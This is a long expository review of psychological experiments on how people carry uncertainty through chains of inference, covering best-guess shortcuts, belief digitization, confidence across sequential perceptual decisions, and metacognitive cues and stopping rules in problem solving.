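The "as if" and best-guess methods agree here because the witness is probably right. They give different answers when the reported fact was unlikely before the testimony. Suppose the defendant is one of many suspects and has only a 5 percent chance of being guilty. The chance that the defendant was at the scene is then 14 percent before the testimony and 39 percent after it. Someone using the best-guess method concludes that the defendant was not there and lowers the probability of guilt to below 1 percent. Someone using the "as if" method treats the testimony as certain and raises the probability of guilt to 32 percent. The correct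 probability is 13 percent.

Shading reduces the likelihood ratio by far too little. Testimony from a witness who is right half the time is no more informative than a coin toss, so its likelihood ratio should be 1, but multiplying 9 by 0.5 gives 4.5.

### Urns, liars and army units

Gettys, Kelly and Peterson studied multistage inference, or reasoning in a chain, in a 1973 paper whose title names the best-guess hypothesis. According to *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty* (Dewitt, Li and colleagues, 2021), the 1973 study showed that people often turn the uncertain answer from one stage into a definite one before they use it in the next.

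Schum, DuCharme and DePitts (1971) found a similar result when they showed people information so briefly that viewers could not be sure what it was. Johnson reports that people drew conclusions that were too strong, and that the error was larger when the information would have been stronger evidence if seen clearly.

Johnson tested the shortcuts on 22 soldiers who had just trained to interpret images. Each problem showed two urns with opposite mixtures of red and blue balls, for example 90 red and 10 blue in one and 10 red and 90 blue in the other. Someone drew five balls from one urn, putting each back before the next draw, and an agent reported the colours. The agents lied at known rates, so their reports were right 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 percent of the time. The soldiers chose the urn they thought likelier and stated the odds in its favour, in 60 problems covering every combination of urns,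 agents and samples.

The soldiers chose the less likely urn only once in 1,320 answers, but the odds they gave were often far off. When the agent was perfectly reliable, their odds were usually too low, an old finding that psychologists call conservatism. As the agents became less reliable, the soldiers lowered their odds much more slowly than they should have. When the agent was right only 60 percent of the time, their odds were generally too high.

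Twenty of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed described the same method. They took the odds for a single ball, multiplied by how many more balls there were of one colour than of the other, and then multiplied by the agent's reliability. For five red balls and the 90–10 urns, this gives 9 × 5 = 45 with a perfectly reliable agent, but the correct odds are 9 to the fifth power, or 59,049. With a 60 percent reliable agent, the method gives 27, but the correct odds are about 5. The method understates the odds when the agent is very reliable and overstates them when the agent is unreliable. At some reliability in between, the two errors cancel, and a soldier using this method can give nearly the right odds.

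Johnson compared each soldier's odds with the predictions of three rules. The average correlation was 0.31 for the correct odds and 0.65 for the method that the soldiers described. It was 0.80 for a rule that took the odds the soldier gave when a perfect agent reported the same balls and multiplied them by the reliability. This last rule has an advantage because it predicts a soldier's answers from his other answers. Still, it isolates how the soldiers handled the doubt, which they treated as a simple discount. Johnson points out that this is not a pure best-guess strategy, since the unreliability did lower their answers. But the soldiers left out the possibility that the agent had seen the opposite colour, which would be evidence for the other urn.

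Johnson's experiment kept the number of stages fixed, but Johnson and Halpin describe another Army study that varied it. Eighteen enlisted men each solved 24 problems, identifying an enemy division as one of three types. Some problems gave a clue about the division, some about a battalion, and some about a company. The soldiers knew how often each type of company appears in each type of battalion, and how often each type of battalion appears in each type of division. Reasoning from a battalion clue to the division therefore involved one intermediate stage, and reasoning from a company clue involved two. All three types of division were equally likely at the start.

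The soldiers' estimates responded to the strength of the clue and of the stages in between, but grew more extreme relative to the correct answers as stages were added. Johnson and Halpin conclude that the soldiers failed to appreciate how much weaker a chain of inferences is than the single inferences in it. They do not say how large the errors were, and they tested only 18 people. But because the problems had known probabilities, the estimates could be checked against correct answers, which is rarely possible in experiments with more lifelike evidence.

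The Army wanted to know whether a computer could do the part that people did badly. In a third experiment, more than 20 intelligence officers took part in a war game or its pilot, judging 50 messages about an enemy unit that might attack, defend or withdraw. Some officers judged only what each message implied about the enemy's posture, while a computer worked out the rest. They gave higher probabilities to what the enemy did, and identified it sooner, than officers without this help. Johnson and Halpin warn that the aided officers may have had an advantage because the researchers had supplied the probabilities for the later stages.

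### Twelve invented trials

Schum and Martin studied evidence closer to what a jury hears. They wrote 12 criminal cases, each with four to six blocks of testimony, and recruited 20 students at Rice University who had never taken a college course in probability. Over five and a half weeks, the students judged the same evidence in three ways:

- For a whole case, they gave one answer, such as "G-10" if the evidence was ten times more probable if the defendant was guilty than if innocent.
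- For each main witness, they gave an answer of the same kind, and the researchers multiplied the answers together.
- For each link in the reasoning, they estimated the probabilities that the formula needs, such as how likely the witness was to place the defendant at the scene if the defendant was not there. Each student made 332 such estimates, and a computer combined them.

Some testimony bore directly on guilt, and some was separated from it by one to three intermediate facts. Ratings were weaker for more remote testimony, both when the students judged each witness as a whole and when the researchers calculated the ratings from the students' probabilities for individual steps. The two sets of ratings typically differed by a factor of 2.2 when no fact intervened and 1.4 when three did. Schum and Martin conclude that the students' reasoning fit Abraham Lincoln's comparison of inference upon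 inference to soup boiled from the shadow of a starved pigeon.

Falling ratings do not prove that the students tracked the number of steps. Testimony about a motive usually has more steps behind it than testimony about opportunity, so the students may have found motives unconvincing for other reasons. Schum and Martin stress that no item of trial evidence has a true strength to compare the answers with, so the experiment also tested whether each person's answers were consistent with one another.

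The students were much less consistent when they judged a whole case in their heads. In 35 percent of cases, their overall answer and the answer calculated from their small probabilities pointed in opposite directions, or one of them was neutral. Overall answers were also weaker. When the evidence favoured guilt, the typical ratio was 2 for whole-case judgments, 5 when the researchers combined the judgments of each witness, and 10 when they combined the small probabilities. People can therefore overrate a long chain and underrate a large body of evidence. The soldiers in the urn experiment made the same two errors, giving too little weight to five reliable balls and too much to an unreliable agent.

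The students also lost track of doubt when two witnesses disagreed. In 48 percent of these cases, they ignored the second witness or treated the contradiction as support, although their own detailed estimates showed that it was evidence in the opposite direction. When two witnesses agreed, the students gave the second about as much weight as the first, which counts the same evidence twice because both reports bear on guilt through the same fact. In the burglary example, one 80 percent witness is worth 2.8, and two independent ones who both place the defendant at the scene are worth 5.8, not the roughly 8 that comes from multiplying 2.8 by itself. The detailed estimates corrected this error too, giving the second witness less weight than the first.

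### Discounting, but too little

As stages were added, the soldiers grew more overconfident and the students' ratings fell. The same person can show both patterns. The table extends the burglary example by placing more uncertain facts between the testimony and guilt. With two such facts, the witness reports seeing the defendant's car at the scene, which suggests that the defendant was there, which suggests guilt. Every link has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the witness is right 80 percent of the time. The shaded answer is 9 times the witness's reliability, times a further 0.9 for each extra link.

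| Uncertain facts between testimony and guilt | Correct likelihood ratio | Best guess | Shaded best guess | Shaded answer divided by correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

A pure best guesser gives the same answer however long the chain is, which does not fit the students' falling ratings. Someone who shades gives a lower answer with each added stage, as the students did, and overstates the evidence by a larger factor each time, as the soldiers did. Nobody has fitted the shading rule to chains of several stages, so the figures only illustrate how the results can agree and do not estimate how people behave. The experiments also measured different things, since the Army compared the soldiers' answers with a correct answer, while Schum and Martin could compare the students' answers only with each other.

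### Treating a likely belief as a certain one

Later experiments removed the witness and looked at ordinary beliefs. In *Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations*, Murphy and Ross (1994) showed people drawings by several children that differed in shape and colour. One boy, Bob, had drawn three of the five triangles. When asked who had probably drawn a new triangle, nearly everyone said Bob, with about 60 percent confidence. But when they predicted its colour, they considered only the colours Bob had used, as though the new triangle were certainly his. The results were similar whether or not the researchers first asked who had drawn it.

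Since a drawing has only one artist, people might naturally settle on one candidate and disregard the rest. In *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, Samuel Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) tested whether people do the same with explanations. They called the habit "digital", and treating an uncertain belief as simply true or false when drawing further inferences is now called belief digitization.

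In their first experiment, people read about a lake that had lost a fish species and a crayfish species. One kind of snail could explain both losses, or two other kinds could explain one loss each. People usually prefer the simpler explanation. They also read how often each explanation leads to a growth of bacteria, and then estimated the probability that the lake had this growth. Sometimes both explanations led to bacteria "occasionally", sometimes only the simpler one "usually" led to bacteria, and sometimes only the more complex one "usually" did. Someone who gave each explanation its proper weight would give a higher estimate in the last two cases than in the first, but the increase would be smaller when the less likely explanation was the one that "usually" led to bacteria.

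People in the second experiment assigned a probability of 66 percent to the simpler explanation and 34 percent to the other. In the third, the researchers replaced the reasoning about causes with stated probabilities of about 65 and 35 percent. In the fourth, they also explained that "occasionally" meant about 20 percent of the time and "usually" about 80 percent.

| Average estimate that the lake has the bacteria | Neither explanation usually leads to it | Only the likelier one does | Only the less likely one does |
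|---|---|---|---|
| People chose an explanation | 51% | 72% | 49% |
| People gave each a probability | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| Probabilities of 65 and 35 percent stated | 66% | 71% | 61% |
| All the numbers stated | 34% | 65% | 48% |

These figures come from the 72 to 91 people in each experiment who consistently rated the likelier explanation at least as probable as the other. Results were similar when the researchers included everyone who had passed the attention checks. In the first experiment, changing what the likelier explanation implied moved the estimates by 0.82 standard deviations, a large effect. Changing what the less likely explanation implied moved them by −0.09, and the data were about eight times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. In the second experiment, the shifts were 0.40 and −0.04. People made their predictions as if the less likely explanation had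 no chance of being right, even though they had just given it a one-in-three chance.

People did much better when they had all the numbers. The less likely explanation then moved their estimates by 0.58 standard deviations, or about 14 percentage points. That is about two-thirds of the correct shift, which is 0.35 × 60, or 21 points. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people can treat the question as a maths problem when they have all the numbers, but fall back on a simpler system of belief when they don't.

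*Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies, including some of those above. The studies made one hypothesis more plausible than the other through its simplicity, its fit with the evidence or explicit probabilities, and they used many versions of the task. People said that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but ignored it when they made predictions. The researchers think this happens because people predict from a hypothesis by imagining a world in which it is true, and it is hard to imagine two such worlds at once.

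Digitization can make an estimate too low as well as too high. Suppose the likelier explanation has a probability of 0.65 and leads to bacteria 20% of the time, while the other has a probability of 0.35 and leads to bacteria 80% of the time. The probability of bacteria is 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.41, but someone who ignores the less likely explanation gets 0.20. Digitization pushes predictions to whatever the favoured belief implies, so the size and direction of the error depend on what the neglected possibility would have implied.

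This also connects the lake experiments with the soldiers and the liars. Most of the soldiers lowered their odds when they doubted a report, while the people judging the lake did not, but neither group asked what would follow if their first guess was wrong. The soldiers could easily include their doubt in the answer because they had a reliability figure to multiply by. The people judging the lake could do so easily only when all four numbers were in front of them.

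### Predicting prices

Johnson and Hill (2017), in *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, tested whether people would be more careful about money. They recruited 400 people online. In one scenario, participants read that a foreign government would probably raise public spending but might cut it instead, and how each policy would probably affect American share prices. In the first pair of experiments, people gave the likelier policy a probability of a little over 80 percent, yet the effect of the less likely policy did not change their predictions.

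In the strictest test, Johnson and Hill told people that the two policies had probabilities of 70 and 30 percent and asked them to predict the value of a share index three months later. People predicted an average gain of 0.33 percent when neither policy was likely to raise prices, 3.57 percent when only the 70 percent policy was, and 0.37 percent when only the 30 percent policy was. Johnson and Hill calculated from people's other answers that the 0.37 percent should have been 1.75 percent. People with more investing experience or knowledge did no better, but they were members of the public who reported their own experience, and professional traders may differ.

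One objection is that people asked what an index will be worth may reasonably name its single most likely value, which depends almost entirely on the more likely policy. Johnson and Hill reply that everyone would have to read the question this way to produce their result, because anyone who read it as a request for an average would have shown some effect. The objection does not apply to their first experiments, or to the lake, because people there gave the probability of an event, which has to include every way the event could happen.

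A more serious weakness is that the words "usually" and "occasionally" moved people's estimates surprisingly little in some of the lake experiments. When the researchers stated the probabilities as 65 and 35 percent, the likelier explanation raised the estimate by only about 5 points. The less likely one should then have raised it by about 3, which an experiment with 91 people could easily miss. Johnson and colleagues therefore used each person's answers to calculate how much the less likely explanation should have mattered to that person. In this comparison people fell short by 9 points, with strong evidence that the gap was real. In the second experiment they fell short by 6 points, and the evidence was weak. The whole set of experiments therefore supports digitization more strongly than any one of them does.

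All of these tasks had one uncertain step followed by one prediction. Johnson and Hill note that real reasoning often involves much longer chains, and they suspect people can't carry uncertainty through all of them. They think following only the most likely possibility may then be a reasonable way to save effort. But the longer the chain, the more overconfident this makes the reasoner. If each of five steps is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five are right is only 0.17, yet a reasoner who treats each step as settled feels no doubt about any of them.

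### People who refuse to guess

An average effect of zero could mean that everyone ignored the less likely possibility, which is called digitization, or that people made different errors that cancelled out. Dewitt and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that digitization describes only some of them.

In one study, 225 people learned about two early-warning tests for cancer, each tried on ten patients. In one version, a blood test had been right six of the seven times it reported cancer, and a scan had been right four of the seven times it reported no cancer. A new patient then got a positive blood test and a clear scan. Nobody would know for 20 years which test was right. The question was whether people's trust in each test should change in the meantime.

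The estimated accuracy of both tests should fall. Given the two reports, the patient has about a 61 percent chance of developing cancer, so the blood test's report has about a 61 percent chance of being right and the scan's about 39 percent. Both are below the tests' past records of six in seven and four in seven, so including the new reports lowers each test's average.

Only six people lowered both estimates. A third of the participants raised their estimate of the better test and lowered the other, which would be right if they knew that the better test had been correct, and 81 percent of this group said they had assumed it was. Another 32 percent changed neither estimate, and most of them said it would be wrong to change either until they knew whether the patient had cancer.

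Both groups were about 75 percent sure that the better test was right. Those who had raised their estimate of it said they would have to be 76 percent sure, on average, before doing so, compared with 84 percent among those who had not. Dewitt and colleagues conclude that both groups saw the same two choices, to accept the likelier answer or to ignore the new result, but set different thresholds for accepting it. They had found similar proportions in two earlier experiments, one about missile strikes and one about a witness to a car accident.

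Some people keep their doubt about a likely belief instead of rounding it up to a certainty, but then cannot use it. Their error is smaller, at least here, because the correct changes were only a few percentage points. The people who accepted the likelier answer changed their trust in the wrong direction. They trusted the blood test more because they had assumed it was right, which would give them a stronger reason to assume the same next time. Dewitt and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, but they have not tested whether it builds up over many patients. They suggest that people may sometimes decide in favour of the weaker test, roughly as often as its record warrants. Their beliefs would then be graded over time even if each judgment is all or nothing.

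## What tells a person that a line of reasoning is getting shaky?

The people who judged the lake came close to allowing for their doubt only when researchers gave them every probability. Few people following a long argument or tracing a fault through a machine have such figures, so they have only a feeling of being more or less sure. To keep track of chain confidence, that feeling would have to reflect the doubt in one step, last until the next, and combine with the doubt that arises there. Experiments with simple visual judgements show that people carry doubt from one judgement to the next, though roughly. In longer reasoning the feeling is less reliable, because it depends on cues such as speed and familiarity, which are only partly related to being right.

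### Two judgements that must both be right

The shortest chain of inferences has two steps, and Van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues (2016) studied one in *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions*. Three people watched patches of dots in which some dots moved in the same direction and the rest moved at random. They first judged whether the dots moved left or right, and answered by looking at a target on that side. A new patch then appeared there, and they judged whether its dots moved up or down. They scored only if both answers were right, and they learned the result only at the end. When they started the second judgement, their only clue to whether the first was right was how sure they felt about it.

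The strength of the motion was random for each patch, from no common motion to about half the dots moving together, so the left-or-right patch held no information about the up-or-down answer. In about a fifth of the trials, people made a single judgement and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. To avoid interrupting the pairs with a question, the researchers estimated confidence in paired judgements from ratings of single judgements with the same motion strength and outcome and a similar response time.

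Their model of each judgement treats it as a running total of evidence. At every instant the dots supply a small, noisy piece of evidence for one direction or the other, and the brain adds the pieces up from zero. The total drifts towards the right answer, faster when the motion is stronger, and wanders because of the noise. The person answers when the total reaches a fixed height on either side, which researchers call the bound. If v is the drift per second, B is the bound and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

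P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB))

average decision time = (B / v) × tanh(vB)

With a drift of 1, raising the bound from 0.7 to 1 increases the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.88 and the average decision time from 0.42 to 0.76 seconds. A person can therefore be more careful by raising the bound.

The same kind of model explains where confidence comes from. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, 2016) reports a separate experiment in which four people judged the direction of motion. They moved a handle to one of four targets, which gave their answer and a high or low confidence together. In the model, two running totals of evidence race each other, one for each direction. Confidence depends on how far the losing total lags behind and on how long the race took, because a slow race usually means weak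 motion. Models that used only one of these two factors fitted much worse. About 0.4 seconds of evidence arrives too late to affect the initial answer, but it sometimes made people change their answer, or more often their confidence, while their hand was moving.

Confidence formed in this way can come close to a probability. Under the scoring rule, a person should have chosen "high" whenever the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The four people's estimated thresholds in the model were 0.71, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.78, so all four were slightly too cautious.

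In the experiment with pairs, all three people were slower and more accurate on the up-or-down judgement when they were more confident in their left-or-right answer. The model that fitted best raised the bound in proportion to that confidence. A simpler explanation is that people have alert spells and careless spells, which would make good answers come in pairs. Van den Berg and colleagues found three results that this cannot explain:

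- The strength of the left-or-right motion, which the computer chose at random, affected how long people took over the up-or-down answer.
- People were slowest of all when a trial contained only an up-or-down judgement. This is what the confidence explanation predicts, because nothing had yet gone wrong.
- The last judgement of one trial had no such effect on the first judgement of the next.

Three people is a small sample, although each completed nine sessions. The researchers dropped a fourth, who missed sessions and was strongly biased towards one answer. The confidence figures were estimates that captured 46 to 68 percent of the variation in each person's ratings. For one of the three, the strength of the left-or-right motion predicted the change in the bound slightly better than estimated confidence did.

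### Why less effort can be sensible

Taking less care over a chain that has probably failed is rational if time is costly. The chance of scoring is the chance that the left-or-right answer was right, multiplied by the chance that the up-or-down answer will be. Doubt about the earlier answer therefore shrinks the benefit of getting the later one right. Suppose each second of looking halves the chance of an up-or-down error, which starts at 0.5:

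| Seconds spent | Chance of a right up-or-down answer | Gain from the last second, if 95% sure of left-or-right | Gain from the last second, if guessing left-or-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If each second of effort is equivalent to losing 0.04 of a point, the confident person should look for three seconds and the guesser for two. Van den Berg and colleagues calculated the policy that earns the most points per unit of time. It also called for a higher bound after a more confident answer, and its predictions resembled the three participants' behavior.

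The three people behaved as though their confidence so far scaled down the value of the next step, which is something like applying the product rule without numbers. After each pair of judgements, they also rated how sure they were that they had ended on the right target, which required both answers to be right. That rating is chain confidence for a chain of two, but the main analysis uses only the ratings of single judgements, so it doesn't show whether confidence in the pair was also close to the product.

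The policy also depends on the fact that nobody in the task could go back to an earlier step. A person who doubts the second step of an argument can usually return to it, and should then spend more effort there. If they hurry through the remaining steps instead, they are more likely to make further mistakes and still will not know whether the second step was wrong.

### How much of the feeling carries over

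In the dot experiment, confidence in one answer affected only how carefully people answered the next question. In most chains of inference, the result of one step also affects what the next step should conclude. *Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions* (Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which the correct answer to one judgement depended on whether the previous answer was correct. In later versions of the task, the correct option was on the right if the previous answer was correct and on the left if it was wrong, and people knew this rule. Someone 80 percent sure of the previous answer should therefore expect the right-hand option with probability 0.8 before seeing the next stimulus.

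An ideal reasoner would choose the left-hand option only if the new evidence for it were strong enough to overcome that expectation. The formula that Lisi, Pabst and Wood (2025), in *Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions*, give for this can be written as

required evidence for left = σ × z(c)

where σ is the typical size of the noise in the evidence, c is confidence in the previous answer, and z(c) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share c of the area below it. A person who guessed the previous answer needs no extra evidence, since z(0.5) is zero. At a confidence of 0.8 the evidence must exceed 0.84σ, and at 0.95 it must exceed 1.64σ.

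Lisi and colleagues found that people used their confidence in an earlier answer to improve a later one, but fell short of the ideal. A model with only a few levels of confidence explained their answers better than one with a continuous scale. *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions* reports that two levels, high and low, were enough.

Sorting confidence into two levels keeps more information than belief digitization, which drops the doubt about a likely belief altogether, but it is too coarse for long chains. Suppose someone files every fairly safe step as "high" and treats it as 0.9. They would assign a confidence of 0.35 to any chain of ten such steps, whether the correct figure was 0.60 (if each step had a confidence of 0.95) or 0.11 (if each had 0.8).

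People may also give the previous answer too little weight. Constant, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, turned the task into a game in which 21 players judged which way two flocks of dots were moving. A correct answer about the first flock put a sheepdog in the correct place, and the second flock then moved to the right. Players did use this rule, since with the weakest motion they judged 71 percent of second flocks correctly, compared with 63 percent of first flocks.

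To see whether players used the rule fully, the researchers compared trials with the same total amount of information. In some, the earlier flock moved more clearly, and in others the later flock did. An ideal player would do equally well in both. At three levels of total information, players judged 70, 76 and 81 percent of the later flocks correctly when the earlier flock was clearer, and 72, 79 and 84 percent when the later flock was clearer. This small gap means that players underused what they had learned from the earlier step. The gap remained when they had to wait two seconds before answering, and when a cue with a known probability replaced the earlier flock. Players made better use of the earlier step when stating their confidence in the later answer than when choosing that answer.

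Steps in an argument usually rest on knowledge, and confidence in knowledge seems to go wrong differently from confidence in perception. Lisi, Pabst and Wood had people judge which patch had more dots and which country had the higher income per person. People were underconfident about the dots. Their confidence about the countries was closer to the right level on average but varied more at random from one question to the next.

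The difference matters in a long chain because a steady bias compounds, while random errors partly cancel. If ten steps each warrant a confidence of 0.9, the whole chain warrants 0.35. Someone who feels 0.85 sure at every step arrives at 0.20, while someone whose feeling swings between 0.85 and 0.95 arrives at 0.34. A noisy feeling could still give a useful total, provided the person combined the steps correctly.

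The players and the dot-watchers trusted an earlier answer too little, whereas the people who judged the lake treated something they thought about 65 percent likely as certain. The tasks differ too much to say why, but perhaps it is because the dot-watchers had just seen the weak evidence themselves, while the lake readers had chosen between two clear stories.

### Doubting one's own doubt

People may be able to form more than two levels of confidence, each a judgement about the one below. In *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition* (Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2022), 12 experienced observers saw two striped patches in each trial, chose the one with wider stripes, and rated their confidence as high or low. After every two trials, they chose which of their two ratings better matched their performance, then rated their confidence in that choice.

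A low confidence rating can be a better rating than a high one. For example, an observer who was guessing and said "low" made a good rating, while one who was barely surer than usual and said "high" made a doubtful one. Observers seem to have understood this, because on average they preferred a low rating to a high one in 34 percent of trials. They would never have done so if they had only been picking the trial they felt surer about.

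Observers did better than chance at every layer, including the highest, where they judged their confidence in their choice between two confidence ratings. On average they fell further below an ideal observer with each layer, although some did better at a higher layer than at a lower one. Recht and colleagues also modelled the observers as having a limited number of confidence levels, and needed about 50 levels to match the data as well as a continuous scale did.

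The findings of fifty and two levels of confidence are hard to reconcile. Recht and colleagues suggest that people keep a fine-grained sense of confidence when a task demands it. People need it to compare two of their own ratings, because they may feel almost equally sure on both trials. Another possible reason is that people have a finer sense of their doubt than their next decision shows, since players in the sheepdog game used earlier information better when they stated their confidence than when they acted on it.

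Three of the 12 observers were authors of the paper, so the result may show what practised people can do. The layers also differ from the steps of a chain, because these observers kept returning to the same judgement instead of building on it. The ability would still help someone working through a long argument decide whether a vague unease is worth acting on.

### The feeling of rightness

People feel uncertain about weak motion because the evidence is faint, but a line in an argument offers no such signal, so the feeling must come from somewhere else. Psychologists use the term meta-reasoning for monitoring one's own reasoning and deciding whether to go on, check or stop. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, compare the monitoring to a thermostat, which measures the temperature in the background and can switch the furnace on or off. In their account, people sense at the start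 whether a problem is solvable, feel more or less sure of each answer they consider, and sometimes feel that they have made a mistake.

The feeling that comes with a first answer, which Ackerman and Thompson call the feeling of rightness, has received the most attention. Researchers measure it with a two-response experiment. People give the first answer that comes to mind, often under a deadline or while doing another task, rate how right it feels, and then take as long as they like to reconsider. In a typical problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

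People who feel strongly that their first answer is right spend little time reconsidering it and rarely change it. When that feeling is weaker, they think longer and change their answer more often. Even after reconsidering, though, people often keep their first answer, so those who end up right were often right from the start.

These results show that the feeling is linked to checking. Whether it causes the checking is one of the open questions Ackerman and Thompson list. If it does, a wrong step that feels right is the most dangerous kind in a chain, because the reasoner does not recheck it, and careful work on the later steps that depend on it cannot correct the error.

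A feeling of error can also follow a mistake. In experiments with problems like the bat and ball, people reported this feeling more strongly after wrong answers than after right ones. Nobody knows yet whether it would make them go back to a problem, because the experimenters gave them no chance to correct their answers.

### Cues that produce the feeling

People judge how likely their reasoning is to be right from indirect cues, usually without noticing, so their sense of confidence is only as reliable as those cues. The most common cue is fluency, or how easily an answer comes. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, found that the speed of a person's first answer predicted how right it felt, both in "if … then" inferences and in problems about base rates.

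Speed itself can make an answer seem right, as an experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe shows. Researchers showed people a problem followed by a proposed solution, such as an anagram and then a word, and varied the delay between them. People judged a solution correct more often when it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, whether or not it was correct. The delay had nothing to do with the solution's quality, so the effect can't be explained by easy problems producing both quick answers and justified confidence.

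Pronounceability and familiarity can also mislead. People judge pronounceable anagrams, such as HIWEN for "whine", to be easier than unpronounceable ones, such as HNWEI, but the pronounceable ones are harder to solve. People are also more confident when they reason about familiar subjects, although their existing beliefs about those subjects can make their logic worse.

One useful cue is a conflict between two possible answers, which makes people slower, less accurate and less sure. *Biased but in Doubt* tested adolescents on conjunction and base-rate problems, some with a description that pointed away from the correct answer. On those problems, older adolescents were about 10 percentage points less confident, and younger ones about 4 points less. Confidence therefore falls somewhat on problems that produce the conjunction fallacy, even though many people still give the wrong answer.

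None of these cues directly measures the number of steps in a chain. Time could be a partial substitute, because longer chains usually take longer to work through and slow answers feel less certain. But it would fail in predictable cases. Twenty smoothly written steps on a familiar subject could feel safer than three awkward ones. People who hear a long argument at a speaker's pace, or read one that someone else has worked out, would get little warning because they didn't do the work of producing it. Practice might teach people to rely on better cues, as mathematicians may do when they read proofs.

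### Settling for less as time passes

Time affects people's standards as well as their confidence. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, gave 44 students word puzzles in which they had to find one word that goes with three others. For "pine", "crab" and "sauce", the answer is "apple". Three seconds after a puzzle appeared, and every 15 seconds after that, the students rated their confidence in the answer they were considering. They rated it once more when they had answered.

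Students grew more confident as they worked on a puzzle. But they were less sure of answers that took them longer, because their confidence on the slowest puzzles started much lower and never caught up.

Ackerman proposes that people require less confidence in an answer the longer they work on it, and that they also limit how long they will try. If students had kept working until they reached a fixed level of confidence, their quick and slow answers would have ended at about the same level. In one group, students' initial confidence averaged 33 on their second-fastest quarter of puzzles, and they kept working. On their slowest quarter, they submitted answers with the same average confidence.

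The students may have submitted slow, low-confidence answers only because they had no alternative. To test this, Ackerman let half of them answer "don't know". Of these 22 students, 19 used the option, after 57 seconds on average, but the group still submitted slow, low-confidence answers. The same pattern appeared with 40 other students who worked on 12 misleading problems, including the bat and ball. Only six of the 20 who could answer "don't know" did so.

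The students' confidence could rise as they worked without contradicting the product rule, because they were not rating a chain of inferences. Someone who tries "apple" with "pine", then "crab", then "sauce" is testing a single answer, and each successful test is a good reason to be surer of it, whereas a new step in a chain is not a reason to be surer of the conclusion. People whose feelings of confidence come mostly from searching and testing may therefore expect confidence to grow with progress, and may feel surer of a long chain just because they are getting further along it. The puzzles cannot show whether this happens.

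The falling standard is a more direct worry. Suppose a reasoner accepts each of the first five steps of an argument only when 95 percent sure of it, but then tires and accepts each of the next five at 80 percent. Confidence in the whole chain would be about 25 percent, compared with 60 percent if the standard had stayed at 95. The students worked on separate puzzles, so it is still a guess that standards also fall from step to step within a single argument. The dot-watchers lowered their standards because they doubted an earlier answer, and a long argument could make people both tired and doubtful.

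The newer version of Ackerman's model adds a point at which people give up. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) reports three experiments with 596 people, in which the confidence at which people stopped trying stayed about the same however long they had worked. In the first experiment, on verbal analogies, slower answers again came with less confidence. The average correlation between time and confidence was between −0.29 and −0.40 for the answers people submitted, and close to zero for those they withdrew. People lowered their standard for accepting an answer as time passed.

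### How well the feelings track accuracy

A feeling of confidence can be accurate in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Ackerman's analogies allow a check on both, because people had to choose an answer and rate it before they could withdraw it:

| Group | Submitted answers: right | Submitted answers: confidence | Withdrawn answers: right | Withdrawn answers: confidence |
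|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 students, "don't know" option | 74% | 73% | 30% | 30% |
| 50 adults online, "don't know" option | 74% | 81% | 34% | 39% |
| 50 adults online, "skip" option | 77% | 80% | 37% | 37% |

The students' feelings were accurate on average. People withdrew about 13 to 15 percent of their answers, and these were right less than half as often as the rest. Another 51 adults who had to submit every answer were overconfident. They felt 75 percent sure but were right 66 percent of the time.

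People are much worse at noticing their mistakes when a problem is misleading. Ackerman recalls an earlier experiment with problems like the bat-and-ball question, in which people got only about 35 percent of their answers right but withdrew just 7 percent. On the word puzzles, people withdrew about 25 percent, even though 55 percent of the answers they did submit were right. A reasoner can therefore expect some warning when a step in a chain feels difficult, but very little when a false step looks obvious.

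People also differ in how accurate their confidence is. According to Ackerman and Thompson, poor performers tend to overestimate how well they did on a task, and strong performers tend to underestimate it. Training has had limited success. When researchers taught university students to solve difficult syllogisms, the students became less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Such training might make someone suitably cautious about a long argument as a whole, but it would not help them find the faulty step.

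### The missing experiment

These experiments cover single judgements, pairs of judgements and whole problems, so they do not answer the question directly. A direct test would give people chains of inferences of different lengths and measure their confidence at every step. A search of the literature found no such experiment, though one may exist.

The closest result comes from *When fast logic meets slow belief*. Researchers gave people simple and complex arguments and asked them to judge either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. People rated their confidence once per problem, from 1 to 3:

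| Question | Simple arguments | Complex arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow? | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Is the conclusion believable? | 2.55 | 2.56 |

Confidence fell with complexity only when people had to judge the logic. This suggests that they felt the difficulty of the reasoning itself, since people who judged only the conclusion were equally sure whether the argument was simple or complex. The drop was 0.21, about a tenth of the scale's range. But a complex argument can be difficult without having more steps, and a single rating at the end cannot show where the doubt arose or whether it grew.

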